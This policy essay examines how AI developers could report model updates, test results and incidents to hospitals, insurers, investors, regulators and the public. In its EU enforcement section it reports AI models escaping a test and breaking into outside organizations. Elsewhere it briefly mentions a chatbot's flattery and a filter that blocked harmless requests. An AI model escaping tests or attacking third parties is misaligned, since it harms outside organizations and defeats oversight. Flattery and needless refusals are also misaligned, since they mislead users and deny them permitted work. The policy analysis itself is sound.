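Any rule that applies only to large changes gives a company a reason to split a large change into several small ones. Suppose a diagnostic program goes through three updates, and each lowers the share of patients it detects by 3 percentage points. On a test like Fibresolve's, where the limit is 10 points, each version might pass a comparison with its predecessor. The total loss is 9 points, and a direct comparison between the last version and the original would probably fail once the margin of error was included.

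So companies should compare each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. Fibresolve's plan also requires every update to meet the performance targets set for the original device. Schnurr suggests that the EU could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but he warns about the extra burden and wants routine updates left out of the rules. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series containing his paper, and they would benefit from that exemption. The periodic check is still a good idea, and a complete change log would make it easier.

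Frequent notices could also overwhelm the people who are supposed to read them. A hospital with 12 AI products that each change twice a month would receive 288 notices a year, more than one per working day. If these are PDFs, staff will soon stop reading them. With standard fields, software could alert the hospital only when a product it uses has a lower score, a new tool or an overdue test. The full log would still help anyone investigating what changed before a mistake.

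Testing costs are a more serious objection. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010), a paper on stored copies of web content, shows that under mild conditions there is one best interval between updates when changes arrive at random and each update has a fixed cost. The staleness formula gives a similar result here. If a report costs *c* dollars and a month with an outdated report does *k* dollars of harm, the average monthly cost is

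*c* ÷ *T* + *k* × (share of time out of date).

Suppose *k* is $50,000 and the system changes twice a month. The cheapest reporting interval is about three days if each report costs $500, and about 17 days if each costs $8,000. Cheaper tests would therefore justify much more frequent reporting. In practice nobody knows *k*, and most of the harm falls on voters or patients, so a company that chose its own interval would probably report too rarely.

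A company should be able to release an urgent fix at once, log the change the same day and finish testing within a set number of days. If OpenAI had needed to run a full set of tests before editing GPT-4o's instructions, the flattery would have gone on longer.

A company shouldn't be able to skip the tests by calling a change a security fix. The retrained hacking filter in Claude Fable 5 also blocked more harmless programming requests, which customers needed to know. For some fixes, publishing the details immediately would help attackers find systems that are still vulnerable. In those cases, the company could withhold the description for a few weeks, but it should publish the new version code immediately so that a hospital investigating a strange answer can see that the system changed.

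## Who would check AI reports and act on them?

A report is worth keeping up to date only if someone reads it and can act on it. Buyers of asset-backed securities had their own money at stake, and they had models that could use the loan data to price the securities. Insurers are the closest equivalent for AI systems, but most don't seem to price AI risk yet. Regulators can do more than any other reader. The European Commission has begun to use its powers, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions.

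Each reader would use the reports for a different decision, and the harm often falls on someone else.

| Reader | Example of a useful field | Decision it could change | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business buyer, such as a hospital | Which patients the developer tested the tool on | Whether to buy it | Mostly patients; the hospital if they sue |
| Insurer | Rate of costly mistakes in tests | The premium | The insurer, for losses the policy covers |
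| Investor in an AI company | Incidents that cost the company customers | Whether to hold the shares | The investor if profits fall; otherwise users |
| Regulator | Overdue safety tests | Whether to inspect or restrict the system | Third parties |
| Researcher | Test settings | What to test again and publish | Third parties |
| Member of the public | Accuracy on voting rules | Whether to trust an answer | The user, or someone who never chose the system |

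### Hospitals and other business buyers

An American health rule from late 2023 is the closest thing to a template for business buyers. It required developers of certified health software to disclose 31 standard facts about how they built, tested and maintained each AI tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. The cards cover the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks and outside validation. More than 96 percent of US hospitals use software certified under the program, the National Law Review reports.

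A children's hospital could use the card to reject a sepsis alarm that the developer had tested only on adults. Its patients would get most of the benefit from that decision.

In January 2026 the federal office that runs the program proposed dropping the cards. The wider package, described in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. HealthLeaders reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the card requirement "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level". The rule was still a proposal in August.

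Nobody seems to have published a count of the hospitals that changed a purchase because of a model card, though one would help to settle the argument. The lack of proof is weak evidence when the requirement was only about a year old; Neilson and colleagues had two years of car-loan deals to study after the SEC's rule took effect. Clinical utility is also a demanding standard for a document meant mainly to help someone choose a product.

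Many other businesses may have nobody to read such a document. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents.

### How an insurer could use a test score

An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has much the same reason to read a report as an investor in car loans. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents. In simplified form:

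premium = (cost per incident × incidents per use × amount of use × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

Suppose a retailer's refund agent handles 100,000 requests a year, makes one mistake per 10,000 requests in tests, and each mistake costs $5,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. An insurer with a 20 percent profit margin and no adjustments would charge a premium of $62,500. If the next version makes twice as many mistakes, the premium rises to $125,000, which gives the retailer a reason to keep the old version or demand a better one.

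Trout and colleagues would use ordinary tests to estimate how often a system fails, and deliberate attempts to break it to estimate how bad a failure could be. They would also ask whether the agent deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends, and how the company tracks versions and incidents. Many of these answers are recorded facts that a template could include. Insurers now rely partly on questionnaires, which policyholders fill out only once a year and often answer incorrectly.

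Fire insurance offers a precedent. Insurers set premiums using an industry schedule that scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply. But fire insurers have had a century to learn how those features affect losses, while AI insurers have little claims history, some of it for systems that have since changed. Trout and colleagues therefore want to use current test results instead of past losses, but nobody yet knows how well those tests predict claims.

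*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen explicitly cover AI, six are older types of policy with "silent" exposure, meaning that they might cover an AI failure although nobody priced it, and six are actual or expected exclusions. Leung and colleagues say most of insurers' exposure is silent. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, so at least one large insurer has long had a reason to study how models change. But the paper is mostly a plan for a market that barely exists, and its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. It also relies on public material, which shows what insurers advertise but not which documents they read before setting a price.

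A large insurer can demand private information from a large customer, as mortgage investors do in Rule 144A deals. Public, machine-readable records would help insurers more with small customers, because reviewing each one thoroughly would cost too much.

Insurers would also protect the public only in part. They pay for harm to outsiders only when the policyholder is legally liable and the policy covers it. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. An insurer that follows this advice has less reason to study the developer's model record, even though the developer's mistakes could harm the most people.

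### Investors and the SEC

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI to the reports that public companies already file. The proposal follows the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity, which requires companies to report a material incident within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. AI incidents would get their own item on that form. Reportable incidents could include a model that misprices loans, a long outage or the sudden loss of a supplier's model.

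Companies would also add an AI section to their annual reports, covering how they use AI, who oversees it, how they test it and which suppliers they depend on. Machine-readable tags would let analysts compare these disclosures across companies.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. Under this proposal, a company would therefore have to report only what meaningfully affects its business. It would not have to report a new model or an edited instruction that did not affect its customers or earnings.

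Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025, and found that most concerned commercial deals and financial results. An AI model rated the tone of those with enough readable text, classing about two thirds as positive and 18 percent as negative. This shows that companies use the form mainly for good news, but not how many incidents they left out.

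The reports proposed under securities law would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were still private when the paper came out in October 2025. The paper also calls for reversing parts of a 2012 law that, among other changes, raised the shareholder threshold for company registration from 500 to 2,000.

Changing that law would not solve the problem of materiality. Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue runs a chatbot that gives 10,000 people the wrong voting deadline. If few of them notice and none sue, the company loses almost nothing, so a shareholder could reasonably ignore the incident even though it matters to any voter who missed the election. This fits the finding in *Whose Risks Count?* that companies' SEC filings seldom disclose the kinds of harm AI does to society.

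### The fields investors wouldn't ask for

One dataset can still serve readers with different interests. While the SEC was writing its loan-level rules, the law professor Howell Jackson pointed out in *Loan-Level Disclosure in Securitization Transactions* (2010) that officials who police discrimination in mortgage lending need many of the same facts as investors. For example, an investor uses a credit score to estimate the chance of default, and an official uses it to compare borrowers who were equally risky.

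The official would need a few more fields: the price the pool paid for each loan, a link to the borrower's closing costs, and a code connecting the loan to the records lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which include the applicant's race.

Suppose two equally risky borrowers each take out a $200,000 mortgage, but the second pays a higher interest rate. The pool pays $204,000 for the first loan and $209,000 for the second, so the lender's markup is $4,000 on the first and $9,000 on the second. One pair proves little, but if thousands of records show larger markups for Black borrowers than for equally risky white borrowers, officials have strong evidence of discrimination.

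Third, Jackson thought records of modified loans could help struggling borrowers negotiate by showing them what terms other lenders had accepted. He doubted that investors or the SEC would propose these additions on their own, and he expected some resistance because borrowers with more bargaining power could cost investors money. To protect privacy, he suggested giving the linking codes only to regulators and to litigants under court supervision. His chapter is an argument about design written before the final rules, so it can't show whether officials used the data this way.

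The same argument applies to the county's voter chatbot. An insurer might want only its overall error rate, but a civil-rights official would want the rate for each language. In the election test of seven AI products, the products failed to answer questions in Spanish more than twice as often as the same questions in English. Adding a language field would take little work if the county already tested in both languages. A template written only for investors or insurers might omit that field, so officials who protect voters should help write the template.

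### Researchers and the public

Researchers quickly checked the training summaries that EU law requires. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The lab graded 38 of the summaries, mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. It had trouble finding them, since some were on pages unconnected to the model's other documents.

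The grades are the lab's own judgments, and it isn't sure that some of the "missing" summaries were required. Its finding about scraped websites is harder to dispute. The template asks for the main domains, but the lab found no provider that listed them, so a newspaper still can't use the summaries to check whether its site was scraped. Google also published one summary for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often revealed important differences. AI Accountability Lab can publicize such gaps and send its findings to the AI Office, but it can't make a company disclose more.

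Most people will never open these documents. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that people neither understand the many disclosures the law requires nor find them useful. American home loans, for example, come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not stop predatory lending.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), although they also found many failures among the 18 policies they studied. They concluded that disclosure works when it changes what users do and their choices then give the company a reason to change. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window is a good example, because diners see it while deciding where to eat.

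I find their account more useful for designing a rule because it explains why some disclosures work. The county could put a notice beside its chatbot: "This assistant got one in five test questions wrong. Check your deadline on the official list." A voter can act on that in seconds. But a patient whose hospital uses a triage assistant can't usually choose another one in an emergency, so even a perfect label wouldn't help. In cases like that, someone who can act for the patient needs to read the reports.

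Companies can also respond to disclosure rules by declaring too much. After American food labels had to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced little risk from doing so. An AI developer could likewise protect itself by stating that all its training data may contain personal information, even though the statement would be useless to everyone else.

### The enforcement gap

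Shen and colleagues argue that laws on AI training data tend to fail in three ways. The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's goal and the facts it requires companies to disclose. California's AB 2013 has this problem, since a novelist can't tell from the general descriptions it requires whether a developer used her book. The impact gap arises when accurate disclosures don't change anyone's behavior, as with the 50 home-loan forms. The enforcement gap arises when no one makes sure that the disclosures a law requires are accurate.

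Nutrition labels, the usual model for AI labels, are poorly enforced. In 1994, 48 percent of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels nevertheless stopped using random sampling to verify them. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

AB 2013 may have an even larger gap, because it names no agency to enforce it. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, and the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can't collect the penalties. An honest disclosure, however, can help a copyright owner sue the developer. A developer could therefore decide that breaking the disclosure law is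 cheaper than obeying it.

### What the European Commission has done since August

European law gives regulators stronger enforcement powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what the AI Office has been able to do since August 2, 2026: demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Refusing a request for information is itself an offense, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains.

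The office prefers to start with technical discussions. Its first regulatory move was to send information requests to more than 30 companies in August (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). A spokesman said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's broke into three other organizations. In October the Commission sent both companies further requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

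It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the act's scope. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The hacked organizations were third parties, and they would have had no warning from a customer's report on a released model.

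The companies disclosed the breaches themselves. If regulators punish only the companies that come forward, others will learn to keep quiet, so the penalty for hiding an incident has to be worse than the consequences of admitting it.

### Making false reports expensive

A regulator with access to the systems could check filed scores by repeating the tests. If it checked 50 of 1,000 records at random each year, and 100 of the 1,000 were false, it would find about five false records, enough to learn that false reporting is common. But it would have only a 5 percent chance of checking any particular record. If a company saves $10 million by hiding a failed test, the fine must therefore exceed $200 million for lying to lose money on average.

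The EU's maximum fine would be large enough for a company with annual revenue above about $6.7 billion (in the same currency). A $2,500 penalty would be far too small. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That cap would be too low for a false statement worth $10 million to the developer, even if the state were certain to detect it.

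Audits could make detection more likely, since an auditor can examine test logs as well as final scores. But the auditor's incentives matter. Mortgage issuers paid the rating agencies and often hired the firms that reviewed their loans. Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer who orders an audit has a better reason to want the truth, because it will have to pay if the system fails. They also suggest lower premiums for customers who give auditors deeper access. Even so, an auditor would need to see the training data to verify most claims about it.

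Whistleblowers can reveal what rerunning a test would miss, such as a decision to file only the best of ten results. SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation. But regulators can't count on receiving such tips, so tips can only supplement inspections.

Competitors are also a useful check on AI reports, because they have expertise and something to gain. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over how it labeled a pomegranate drink. An AI company that loses a contract to a rival with inflated test scores would have a similar motive to investigate.

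Finally, customers could sue over false entries. Buyers in a registered ABS offering can do so without proving that the issuer was careless, but the AI Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue. A hospital could write the supplier's record into its contract as a warranty, as buyers of mortgage pools do. The supplier should warrant that it ran the test as described and reported every run, but not that the next 500 questions will produce the same score, because even an honest test result varies by chance.
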